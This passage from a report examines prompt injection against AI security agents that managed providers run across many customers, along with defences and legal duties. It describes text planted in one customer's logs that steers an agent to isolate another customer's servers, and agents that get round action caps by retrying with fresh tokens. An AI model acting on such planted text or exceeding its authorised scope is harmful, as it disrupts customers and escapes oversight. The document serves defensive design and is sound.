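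Splitting the job between two components limits the actions that planted text can trigger. McKerchar cites the "Agents Rule of Two", under which an agent should do at most two of three things: read untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change anything outside itself. A provider's response agent does all three. In a split design, one model reads the logs but has no tools that change anything. It fills in a form with the type of attack, the machine and a recommended action, each from a fixed list. A second component acts on the form without seeing the logs.

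Bhattarai and Vu put a gate between the model and the trusted software that carries out its actions. The model proposes an action from a limited vocabulary, and the gate, a program with fixed rules, allows or refuses it. The gate contains no language model, so persuasive text has no effect on it.

The gate can only enforce rules that someone has written. SC Media's *After the identity fix*, a commentary by the engineer Nik Kale, points out that a valid, narrow credential doesn't show that anyone wanted the action. Kale proposes that software other than the model sign a record of the user's original request, and that each tool check its next action against that record. Users don't request each isolation that a provider's agent carries out, so the signed record would have to describe the case, including the customer, the alert and the machines involved. The gate could then refuse to isolate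 A's mail server over an alert on one laptop.

This still leaves the verdict open to attack. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that their design stops forbidden actions but not harmful ones that the rules permit. An intruder could persuade the reading model that a break-in is a harmless test. Limiting the model to fixed answers didn't prevent this in Pandey and Bhujang's test.

The split also makes the agent less flexible, because engineers have to define every action in advance. McKerchar reports that no mainstream agent software had adopted this kind of separation when he wrote.

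### Human approval

Approval works best when it covers only the actions that could do lasting or widespread harm. Shah recommends that software sort an agent's actions by risk, letting the agent read freely, requiring approval for changes, and blocking commands that alter permissions or open a shell. McKerchar advises approving safe and frequent actions automatically and reserving human review for rare and irreversible ones. The table illustrates how the provider with 200 customers could combine these ideas, though no provider has published this scheme.

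| Action in a case at customer A | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Search A's logs | The agent |
| Isolate a laptop that is part of the case | The agent, immediately |
| Isolate a server, delete data or run a script at A | An analyst |
| Change a rule or block list that other customers use | An analyst, followed by a staged release |
| Change permissions or act at another customer | Nobody, from within this case |

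The government guidance is stricter than most vendors are. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out isolating a hospital's server. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it also calls for human approval wherever a mistake would have serious consequences, such as when resetting a system or deleting critical records. In a notice two months later, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was more encouraging about cyber defence, saying agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. It recommended starting with lower-risk uses and giving agents more freedom as confidence grows.

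How an approval works matters as much as requiring one. A hijacked agent might press a simple "OK" button itself, so McKerchar recommends tying each approval to one request with a passkey, the fingerprint or face check that many phones and laptops already have. The analyst should also see the customer, the machine and the original log entries, because planted text could corrupt the agent's summary and mislead an analyst who sees nothing else.

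### Limits on actions and on customers

Capping the number of actions slows a hijacked agent, but capping the number of customers whose systems it can change does more to limit cross-customer damage. An agent that had to stop after changing systems at two customers could cause an outage at only one customer besides customer A, however many calls it made.

Limits on an agent have to be enforced outside the agent. *AgentCap* (2026) describes signed tokens that each specify one agent, one action, one resource, an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. A gateway checks how many calls are left before allowing another. If the agent delegates work, the new token can't allow more calls or expire later than the original.

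Such a limit fails if the agent can get another token. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen without an attacker, because agents retry failed steps, change their plans and restart after crashes. The agent then uses a valid, unused token to repeat an action that someone approved once. The issuer therefore has to keep a lasting count of what it has authorised. In the arrangement described above, the broker would keep this count for each case and for each customer, and renewing a 30-minute token would not reset it.

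A customer cap can also slow the response to a real emergency. Huntress confirmed unauthorised access to 162 tenants in October 2026. If all of them had been one provider's customers, an agent limited to ten customers an hour would have needed 16 hours to respond. Someone on duty must therefore be able to lift the cap, preferably for one named action and not for the whole agent.

### Releasing shared rules in stages

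Separate credentials for each case don't protect the block lists, detection rules and memories that customers share. McKerchar proposes that when an agent suggests a change to its own tools or permissions, automatic tests check the change and a person has to accept it before it takes effect. The same control would suit these shared stores, though such reviews can take hours. McKerchar also recommends logging every write to an agent's memory as a security event.

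A provider can then release an accepted rule gradually, for example to 2 customers, then 20, then all 200. If the rule blocks a domain that many businesses need, the first two customers will notice while the other 198 keep working. Webroot's faulty 2017 rule spread too quickly for such a warning.

Releasing a rule in stages leaves later customers unprotected for longer during a real attack. The October sweep through ConnectWise lasted two hours and 21 minutes, so a release with an hour between stages would have reached the last customers when the attack was nearly over. The analyst could shorten the wait by running the new rule everywhere at once but only recording what it would have blocked. If 110 of the 200 customers turn out to use the domain every day, the analyst can drop the rule before it causes any harm. In an obvious emergency, the analyst could skip the stages with a second person's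 approval.

Staged release works poorly for suppression rules because a bad rule breaks nothing at the first two customers, so nobody complains. It is safer to apply each rule only to the customer whose false alarms prompted it.

### A stop control for all customers

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends having a way to interrupt or halt agents. A provider needs one that works for every customer at once and doesn't pass through the agent. The broker is a natural place for it, because it can refuse new tokens and revoke existing ones. If it only refused new ones, an agent that isolated five machines a minute could isolate another 150 before a 30-minute token expired.

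Revoking an agent's token doesn't cancel orders that a platform has already accepted. For example, Microsoft's platform repeatedly tries to carry out an order to isolate a machine that is switched off. Stopping the agent completely therefore also requires cancelling waiting orders and listing completed actions for staff to reverse.

Attackers could also exploit the stop control. If a burst of strange behaviour halts the agent automatically, an intruder could cause one at 3 a.m. and leave 200 customers with slower protection. Kaseya's precautionary shutdown showed how much a halt can harm customers whom the attack never touched. A provider can reduce this harm by stopping only the response actions, while log collection, fixed playbooks and human analysts continue.

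### Does approval make containment too slow?

Vendors can reasonably object that waiting for an analyst's approval gives attackers more time. Blackpoint Cyber advertises an average containment time of under two minutes, and McKerchar estimates that an approval takes from seconds to minutes. The November 2026 add-on attack reached about 96 machines in its first ten minutes. At that rate, a five-minute approval delay could have let the attackers reach roughly 48 more.

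This argument applies mainly to approval for every action. If the agent's credential covers only customer A, it can isolate A's laptops immediately without putting anyone else at risk, so separation between customers makes fast automation acceptable. CrowdStrike's agents took 8.5 minutes on average to investigate a case, so a one-minute approval would add about 12%. Approval is still a real delay for servers and scripts, where a wrong action does the most harm. Customers could reasonably choose differently, and a factory might accept more risk of infection than a hospital would accept of an outage.

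Reviewers also start approving requests without reading them when the requests come too often, according to McKerchar, though he gives no measurements. Very precise permissions can make this worse. *Beyond OAuth* (2026), a paper on describing agents' permissions, notes that a permission as specific as "send $100 to Bob" needs renewing for every call, so the user ends up confirming every step.

Analysts' workload depends on how many actions need human approval. As an invented example, suppose each of the 200 customers has one response action a week, or about 29 a day in total. If four fifths are small and reversible enough to skip review, analysts would review about six a day, few enough to read properly. But an outbreak could bring hundreds of requests in an hour. Analysts would then want to approve the same action for many customers with one click, which could let an attacker reach all of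 them at once. A provider could require two people for such a group approval.

### Does separation destroy the view across customers?

Providers sell the ability to notice the same attacker at several customers. If they separated customers completely, they would lose combined views such as the one in CrowdStrike's parent account.

A provider can keep most of its view across customers if the component that searches across them can't act on them. Ordinary software can search all 200 customers' logs for an exact file fingerprint, address or account name and return a count. The agent working on A's case would be told that a file had appeared at three other customers, but not their names or any text from their logs. If the count looked serious, the software would open a new case with a new credential at each of the three. Huntress could have found the account name "oldadmin" at several victims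 this way.

The same count would show whether other customers depend on a domain before anyone blocks it. It would also limit what planted text can do, because a program that matches exact strings doesn't follow instructions.

Exact matching misses attackers who change their file names and addresses at each victim. A language model might recognise the similarity, but it would have to read attackers' text from many customers. A provider could let the model read but not act, and send its findings to a person. An injection could still distort those findings or leak one customer's data into another's report. No study has measured how many attacks a provider would miss with exact matching alone, so it is hard to judge whether using the model would be worth these risks.

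### Can small providers afford it?

The most useful protection, locking each token to one customer, may also be among the easiest to build. In CrowdStrike, it takes one extra field in a request. Praetorian's security product already does this for each child account, so nobody has to create 200 logins. Dantuluri and Sundi's experimental broker was about 160 lines of code. A working one would need more, including secure storage for the parent credential and a version for each platform the provider uses.

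Analysts' time costs more than the tokens an agent uses. A provider with five analysts may have nobody awake at night to approve an action, and carefully reviewing every shared rule takes time away from investigating alerts. The cheapest safe choice for such a firm is an agent that can read one customer's logs and alert a person but can't change anything. Shah notes that an agent like this can't be exploited to run code or raise permissions, whatever text an attacker plants. The firm's customers would wait longer for containment, and a wrong verdict from the agent could still hide an attack.

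Many small providers will instead buy an agent from a larger vendor and depend on the vendor's design. They can still ask which customers the agent's credential covers.

### What a customer can ask to see

A customer can't inspect a provider's system from its own tenant, and a written assurance says little about how the agent behaves. A provider that has built these protections should be able to demonstrate them with two test tenants, one standing in for customer A and the other for customer B:

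1. In a case at test tenant A, a member of staff plays the hijacked agent and tries to isolate a machine at test tenant B. The platform should refuse the call, and the log should show the refusal.
2. The provider shows the token from a recent case, including the customers it covers, when it expires and which program requested it. It then shows that the agent's account can't read the parent credential or change the customer recorded for a case.
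3. The agent proposes blocking a harmless domain. The customer watches who approves the change, which tenants receive it first, and how long it takes to reach the rest.
4. An analyst opens a request for approval. The screen should show the original log entries and the affected customer, as well as the agent's summary.
5. The test agent exceeds its limit on actions or customers, restarts and tries again with a new token. Staff then use the stop control, and the customer times how long the last action takes to end and checks which protections are still running.
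6. The customer picks a past action on one of its own machines, and the provider finds the text that the agent had read before taking it.

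## What do providers owe their customers under law and contract?

Suppose text planted in customer A's logs leads the provider's agent to isolate customer B's main server, and B's staff can't work the next day. In the EU, the provider may have to tell a government authority within 24 hours, depending on the size of the damage and whether anyone suspects an attacker. Whether B gets an explanation or compensation depends mostly on its contract, which probably limits the provider's liability.

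Many of the rules were written for break-ins. In this case, the agent used its own credential, so the event looks like a malfunction until someone finds the text that hijacked the agent in customer A's logs. Some of the provider's duties apply to malfunctions, but others apply only to attacks.

### What the EU requires

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, generally covers managed security providers with at least 50 staff, and smaller ones whose turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. A provider must send its national authority an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report about a month later. Member states had to turn the directive into national law by October 2024, and several were late, so the details depend on the country.

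The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) defines "significant" for managed security providers. It has been in force since 7 November 2024, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Implementing Regulation Developing NIS2 Rules for Certain Digital Service Providers*, and applies without national legislation. An incident is significant if any of these is true:

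- It costs the provider, or could cost it, more than €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower.
- It causes, or could cause, a death or considerable damage to someone's health.
- Someone gains unauthorised access, apparently with malicious intent, that could cause severe disruption.
- The service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, or limited for more than 5% of its users for over an hour.
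- An apparently malicious act compromises the confidentiality, integrity or authenticity of data related to the service, however few customers it affects.
- The same kind of compromise happens without apparent malice and affects more than 5% of users.

Suppose the provider with 200 customers has 60 staff, and its customers are all the same size and each pay €30,000 a year. Its turnover is €6 million, so the loss threshold is €300,000, and more than 5% of users means at least 11 customers. The table shows how the rules might apply to this provider.

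| What happened | Reportable if the provider suspects an attacker? | Reportable if it looks like a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent isolated B's main server | Possibly | Only if the possible cost or danger to health is high enough |
| The agent read B's records during A's case | Yes | Not for B alone, but yes for 11 or more customers |
| The agent blocked a harmless domain for all 200 customers | Probably | Probably, if a bad entry counts as compromised data |
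| Staff halted every response action for two hours | Yes | Yes |

The criteria leave a gap in the first row. Isolating B's server stops B's business, but the provider's monitoring service keeps running, so the criterion on unavailable services doesn't apply. The criteria on compromised data don't mention availability. If there was an attacker, it is unclear whether steering an agent with planted text counts as "unauthorised access". The intruder did break into A's server, but the Commission's explanatory text describes access to the provider's own systems.

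The loss criterion partly closes the gap because it includes losses that an incident could have caused. A provider that stopped its agent after one server might still have to report the incident because the agent could have isolated hundreds. Two or more incidents within six months with the same apparent root cause also count as one incident if their combined losses pass the threshold, and providers must check for this every quarter.

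Halting the agent can itself create a duty to report. The Commission treats a service as limited when some of its functions are missing, so a provider that switches off all response actions for more than an hour would probably have to report it.

The deadlines run from when the provider is reasonably certain that a significant incident has occurred. Suppose B's staff call at 8 a.m. on Monday, and by 11 a.m. analysts have established that the agent isolated the server and that the incident is significant. The early warning is due by 11 a.m. on Tuesday and the notification by 11 a.m. on Thursday. If analysts first judge it a minor mistake and then find the planted text on Wednesday, they have to reassess it. A provider can't postpone the deadlines by leaving B's complaint unexamined, because it must promptly assess suspicious events, including those that customers report.

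None of these reports goes to B. NIS2 requires providers to notify customers "where appropriate" of significant incidents likely to affect their service, so B's right to notice is arguable if its monitoring never stopped. EU data protection law gives B a firmer right, because a provider that handles personal data for B must tell B about a personal data breach, even an accidental one, without undue delay. European regulators also count a temporary loss of access to personal data as a breach, so isolating a server that holds patient records could qualify.

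Other duties apply before anything goes wrong. European Commission rules require providers to test changes to software and configuration for their likely impact, and to document any emergency change that skips the normal procedure. If a shared block list counts as configuration, a provider whose agent updates it for 200 customers without a test would break this rule even if the update caused no harm. Providers must also log what administrative accounts do and protect the logs from alteration. Smaller providers may use substitutes, such as closer monitoring, if their size prevents them from meeting a requirement.

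One rule requires covered companies to let service providers connect only after an authorisation request and for a set time, such as the length of a maintenance visit. This fits managed detection awkwardly, because a cloud company that buys round-the-clock monitoring can hardly approve each connection in advance. A separate credential for each case would come close to what the rule describes.

A 2025 EU law also allows certification schemes for managed security services, and the Commission asked ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to draft one. Certification is voluntary unless another law requires it. A certificate might help B choose a provider, but it would not require the provider to explain an incident to B.

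### The UK's unfinished law

The UK's current rules do not cover managed service providers as a category. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend them to medium and large providers, including firms that provide cyber security services, according to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the bill would apply whether or not the provider is established in the UK.

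The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), as first introduced, would require providers to report incidents to the regulator within 24 and 72 hours, as in the EU, and to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) at the same time. A separate clause would require them to inform customers likely to have been affected, so B's claim to be told would be clearer than under NIS2.

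The Bill was still in Parliament at the end of November 2026. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even after the Bill becomes law, the duties on managed service providers will start only when ministers make further regulations, following a consultation and an adjustment period. A UK provider therefore did not yet owe B a notice under the Bill.

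The Bill would probably cover an AI agent's mistake. The existing rules require organisations to manage risks such as equipment failure and human error, and the Bill extends reporting to incidents that could cause significant harm but have not yet done so. Later regulations will set how serious a mistake has to be for the Bill to cover it.

In October 2026 the UK government also turned its attention to AI agents. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) reports that the NCSC and the AI Security Institute are working on how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents, and that the government will look at how organisations could report near misses. If planted text led an agent to request one of B's machines and the platform refused, that would be a near miss. B would be unharmed, but regulators could learn from a report that someone had tried this attack. Telecompaper's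 *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment tabled on 19 October to help the government learn how AI-related incidents happen.

### A patchwork in the United States

The US has no general federal law that requires a security provider to tell customer B what happened. The rules depend on B's business:

- If B is a bank, a 2021 rule by the federal banking regulators requires certain service providers to notify it as soon as possible when an incident materially disrupts their service, or is likely to, for four hours or more. An accident counts.
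- If B is listed on a stock exchange, a 2023 rule by the Securities and Exchange Commission requires B to disclose a material incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule covers outside systems that B uses, and the Commission said when adopting it that an accident could qualify.
- If the agent exposed personal information about B's customers or staff, state breach laws may apply. Most concern unauthorised access to or acquisition of data, so an isolated server alone would not trigger them.

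The listed company's duty is awkward for B, because B has to judge how serious the incident is while the provider holds most of the evidence.

Once CISA's final rule takes effect, a 2022 federal law will require critical infrastructure companies to report major incidents to CISA within 72 hours. CISA had postponed that rule to May 2026. The law covers events that occur without lawful authority, and B gave the provider authority to isolate B's machines, so the law might not cover a plain mistake by the agent.

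### What official guidance recommends

Government guidance goes further than these laws but doesn't bind private companies. *Protecting Against Cyber Threats to Managed Service Providers and their Customers*, which the NCSC published in May 2022 with agencies in the US, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, tells providers to separate customers' data from each other's and from their own networks. It also says, "Do not reuse admin credentials across multiple customers." Customers should write that rule into their contracts. An agent that uses one parent credential for every customer is hard to reconcile with this advice, though the agencies were probably thinking of shared passwords.

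The advisory addresses B's problem better than most of the laws do. It recommends contracts that specify how and when the provider will tell a customer about an incident affecting the customer's environment. Customers that pay for monitoring should also require notice of suspected incidents on the provider's own infrastructure and be able to see the provider's activities and connections in their networks. The agencies advise organisations to keep their most important logs for at least six months.

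CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance on agentic AI on 1 May, four years after that advisory. For agentic AI, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise "never granting it broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems". They also tell organisations to "prevent agents from autonomously executing high impact actions or outputs without prior human approval". The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. A provider that lets its model judge whether a case is uncertain enough to escalate departs at least partly from this advice.

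The guidance also warns that when several agents share a task, it may be hard to tell which one caused an error, so it advises organisations to assign legal accountability and responsibility for errors in advance. The agencies don't say how a provider and its customers should divide that responsibility. In its July notice, the Australian Signals Directorate added that people should be able to review an agent's actions and reverse them where necessary.

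### Authority to act and limits on liability

B's contract sets out what the provider may do at B without asking. Sophos, for example, has let its managed detection customers choose whether its analysts act only with the customer's consent or contain the threat first and report afterwards. B may have authorised the provider to isolate machines when it sees a threat at B. Text in A's logs isn't evidence of a threat at B, so B could argue that the isolation went beyond its permission. The argument would be stronger if the contract required evidence from B for any action there and named servers that nobody may isolate without a phone call.

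The European Commission lists terms that covered companies should include, where appropriate, in contracts with their suppliers. These include prompt notice of incidents that put the buyer at risk, a right to audit or to receive audit reports, and rules for subcontractors. A provider should therefore seek these terms from the company that sells it the agent. B would have to seek them from the provider only if B were itself a covered type of company, such as a cloud service. A dental practice is not covered, so it would have to ask for the terms on its own initiative.

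After the CrowdStrike outage, Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million, and CrowdStrike's lawyer replied that the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions. Delta sued, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed it to pursue most of its claims, including gross negligence, which liability caps often don't cover. Because no attacker was involved, the dispute is a good guide to how a customer might argue over an agent's mistake. The customer would have to show much more than an error. A provider that gave one agent unrestricted access to every customer, against published government advice, might be easier to accuse of gross negligence than one that tried to keep customers separate but failed.

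Suppose the illustrative provider's contract caps liability at one year's fees, €30,000, and B loses €200,000. B can recover at most 15% of its loss. If the attack cost each of the 199 other customers the same amount, they would lose €39.8 million together and could claim at most €5.97 million, nearly the provider's whole annual turnover. Without a cap, the claims would probably bankrupt the provider and leave its customers without compensation or protection.

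A liability cap can also keep an incident below the EU's reporting threshold, because the provider's losses include compensation to customers. At €30,000 per customer, compensation alone would pass the €300,000 threshold only with the eleventh customer. Staff overtime, lawyers and investigators also count towards the losses, so the provider would probably reach the threshold sooner.

B's claim is weaker still if it bought the service through a general IT company, because it may have no contract with the provider. B would then claim against the IT company, which would claim against the provider, which might claim against the agent's vendor. Each contract can have its own liability cap and exclusions. A regulator could fine the provider, but B would not receive the money.

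### When many policyholders claim at once

B might have its own cyber insurance. Some policies cover business lost to an attack but not to a supplier's malfunction, unless the customer has bought that cover too. B's claim could therefore depend on whether the provider finds the planted text and tells B about it. Many policies also exclude the first eight to twelve hours of an outage, so B might collect nothing if its server were offline for six hours.

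Insurers worry about events that produce thousands of claims on the same day. Lloyd's of London told insurers in its market to exclude certain state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies from March 2023, because the losses could exceed what the market can absorb. The exclusion had to cover attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function. An attack on 199 small businesses would be very unlikely to do that, but Microsoft linked the October 2026 attack through ConnectWise to a China-aligned group, which shows that a dispute over a claim could involve who carried out the attack.

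In practice, insurance covers only part of a widespread loss. Parametrix estimated that insurers would pay no more than 10% to 20% of the Fortune 500's direct losses from the CrowdStrike outage, because many companies bear a large share of their losses themselves and their policy limits are low.

The provider's liability insurance can run out in the same way. Insurers may treat every claim caused by one hijacked agent as a single event with a single limit. If that limit were €5 million, the 199 customers would get about €25,000 each, before legal costs. A customer that checks only whether its provider is insured would miss how small its share could be when everyone claims together.

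### Telling customer B without exposing customer A

B needs to know why its server went offline, and part of the reason is that an intruder broke into A and planted text there. A may have a contractual right to keep this confidential, and may not yet have told its own staff, customers or regulator. The rules and guidance above don't cover how a provider should settle this conflict.

The provider can usually explain most of the incident without naming A. It can tell B when the agent acted, what it read and changed at B, and that the instruction came from another customer's telemetry. It can also share the attacker's internet addresses or file fingerprints, so B can search its own systems for them. The planted text is harder to share, because it may contain A's machine names or describe A's business. Removing A's name may not hide its identity when the provider has few customers, or when A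 and B are dental practices in the same town.

B also has good reason to doubt an explanation that doesn't name A, since "another customer was hacked" could be an excuse for a faulty agent. An independent investigator could read A's logs under a confidentiality agreement and confirm the cause to B and B's insurer. Meanwhile, the provider can give its regulator the full account without sharing A's details with B.

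Settling this before an incident would be simpler. Every customer's contract could let the provider share technical details of an attack with other affected customers, without the customer's name, and guarantee each customer the same kind of information in return. A would give up some secrecy but would get an explanation if the next planted text were in B's logs.

An attacker who signed up as a customer would also learn from a customer notice that the attack had worked. A provider might therefore tell the affected customers first and give the others technical details only after it has closed the route the attack used.
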